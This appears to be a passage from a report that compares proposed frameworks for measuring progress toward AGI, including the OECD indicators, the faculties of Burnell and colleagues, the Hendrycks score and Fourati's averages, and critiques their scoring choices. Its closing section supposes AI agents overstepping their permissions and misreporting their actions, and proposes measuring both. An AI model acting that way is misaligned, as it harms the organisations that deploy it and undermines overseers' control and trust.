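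A single number still leaves room for selective reporting, because somebody chooses the weights and the rule for combining scores, and readers are less likely to notice those choices. Publishing the full profile of scores, with blanks for anything untested, would make selective reporting easier to spot. Anyone who wants an overall verdict for a particular purpose can announce the rule before the results are in.

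### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators use nine separate scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge (with learning and memory), vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI has solved, to level 5, for performance that matches all aspects of the human ability. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The experts used formal tests where suitable ones existed and otherwise relied on their own judgement.

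On this scale, AI had reached level 3 in language, knowledge and vision, and could also produce the surprising work that level 3 of creativity requires. It was at level 2 in social interaction and between 2 and 3 in metacognition. The problem-solving scale, which Forbus co-wrote, shows how hard it can be to assign a single level even to one ability. Language models could take in problems in everyday language, as level 3 requires, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1.

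At level 2 of the metacognition scale, for example, an assistant does a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, replaces unavailable products, and asks the customer only when in doubt. At level 4, it fills in paperwork and has to work out whether it has all the attachments or must ask somebody for them. The OECD found that agents usually performed below level 3, but it based the scale partly on three benchmarks for language models, which may be poor tests of an agent at work.

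The OECD's ratings date from November 2024, and some are clearly out of date. The OECD described language models as lacking advanced reasoning, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Also, some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD acknowledges this and published the indicators as a beta version.

The scales describe the best that AI in general can do, and the best system may differ from scale to scale. For example, level 3 in vision includes the software of advanced self-driving cars, while level 3 in language refers to chatbots. The nine ratings together therefore do not describe any one system. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could mark human-level general intelligence. This makes sense only if a single system has to reach level 5 on all nine scales, because nine specialized systems could otherwise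 reach it on one scale each without any of them being general.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these eight.

To build a profile, testers would give a system many private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. The framework evaluates the whole system, including its tools, so people must have the same tools. It includes a caveat that tools can spoil some tests. For example, a history quiz no longer measures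 a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

Burnell and colleagues consider a system to have significant cognitive weaknesses if it scores below the human median on even one of ten faculties. Most people would also fail this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated in humans, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one in eleven would be. So a system that is above the median on all ten is much more versatile than a typical adult. This may be a sensible standard for a machine meant to do almost anything, but calling it average human ability would be misleading.

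The paper profiles three hypothetical systems but no real ones. Many of the necessary tests don't exist yet, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build some.

Weak Layer objects that the list leaves out creativity and gives morality too little prominence. Burnell and colleagues respond to the first point that judgments of the quality of creative work are too subjective, and that the list already includes parts of creativity such as flexible thinking. They deliberately exclude a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, but consider them critical for decisions about deployment. They also say that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the work it is meant to do.

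### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on human ability tests. Their framework covers ten domains worth up to 10 points each, so a score of 100 would mean AGI. It describes the tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions and anyone can grade a system by hand, so two careful graders might arrive at different totals.

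| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points that separate the models come from vision and from hearing and speech, where GPT-4 scored zero. Someone interested only in how well models think would want to exclude those ten points, but they matter to someone who needs a system that can follow a film.

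Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90 and still have no long-term memory, so they recommend also publishing the profile of separate scores behind the total. They also warn that a strength can disguise a weakness. For example, a model that can read very long inputs may seem to remember a project because somebody gives it the whole history again each time, but this gets expensive and stops working once the project has gone on for weeks. In August 2026, their project website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published totals do not show how far later models have progressed.

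### Grading by the weakest area

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system must be competent everywhere, so a strength in one domain should not cancel a failure in another. He uses a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the x's are the scores on n domains, and a lower p gives weak domains more influence. When p = 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches zero, it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which would give system A in the earlier example a score of only 30. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

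Fourati applies this to the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 gets 58% with the arithmetic mean (one percentage point more than they report), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. For an overall score, he averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% is largely an artefact of how Fourati handles GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A zero would make any geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. If he had used a hundredth, GPT-5 would score about 39%, and if he had used a millionth of a millionth, it would score about 4%. No memory test could distinguish between these replacement values. The same problem partly affects his overall score.

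Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages from unrelated tests can be close by chance. Opus 5 has since scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't imply that its long-term memory is almost perfect.

Przemyslaw Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) scores systems on ten axes, including autonomy, self-revision, social coordination, embodiment and economic output, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. The autonomy score rises with the number of actions a system takes without interruption, up to a limit. An agent that does a job in 100 actions could therefore seem more autonomous than one that does the same job in ten. Any system that scores zero on embodiment would also score zero overall, unless the scale's users set the weight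 of that axis to zero. The paper's experiments use synthetic data, so it is unclear how real systems would rank.

The second proposal, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), treats the profile as the main result and a single score as optional. It groups tests into families and records a system's worst result in each. A system reaches a level only if it passes that level's threshold in every family.

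Grading by the worst result makes a weakness hard to hide, but it also magnifies measurement error. Suppose a system's true ability is 65 in each of ten areas, and each test has a typical error of 5 points. Its lowest score will average about 57. Adding more tests can lower the worst result but never raise it, so two systems need the same tests for a fair comparison. A developer who wants to improve the grade also has no reason to work on anything except the weakest area.

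### What the profiles leave out

The proposals differ in who makes the human comparison and how, and few of them have published results for real systems.

| Proposal | Dimensions | Human anchor | Who rates | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 9 scales, 5 levels each | Average people or experts, depending on the scale | Experts, with tests where available | State of the art in November 2024, mostly levels 2 and 3 |
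| Burnell and colleagues | 10 faculties | Adults with upper secondary education | Testers, with an independent audit | None for real systems |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 domains | Well-educated adult | Anyone, by hand | GPT-4 27%, GPT-5 57% |
| Fourati | The same 10 domains | The same | Calculated from the scores above | GPT-4 7%, GPT-5 24% |
| Chojecki's ten-axis scale | 10 axes | Varies, for example a team of experts | Fixed scoring rules | Synthetic data only |

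They also differ in how much of this report's subject they cover. Fourati's index has the same coverage as the scores it uses.

| Proposal | Autonomy | Self-monitoring | Social intelligence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Only within other scales | Own scale | Own scale | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | No | Metacognition | Social cognition | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Only indirectly, through false memories | Spread over several domains | No |
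| Chojecki's ten-axis scale | Own axis | Partly, as self-revision | Coordination with others | No axis of its own |

In the OECD's scales, autonomy appears mainly at the top of the creativity scale, where a system decides for itself what to produce and when. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure cognitive ability rather than economic usefulness, and they treat AI that can sustain itself or carry out AI research without people as separate from AGI. Their domains include some social skills, such as theory of mind (under reasoning) and recognizing facial expressions (under vision). A system that was bad with people would lose a few points in several domains, and a reader couldn't tell why from its total score.

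None of these profiles has a dimension for responsibility. Blame and liability may not belong in one, but a profile could include how well an agent stays within its permissions and how honestly it reports what it did.

A human percentile would be a poor way to express how often an agent oversteps its authority. Suppose the median office worker and an agent each do so once in 10,000 actions. If the worker takes 50,000 actions a year, she will overstep five times. A company whose agents take a billion actions will have 100,000 violations, even though its agents match the human median.
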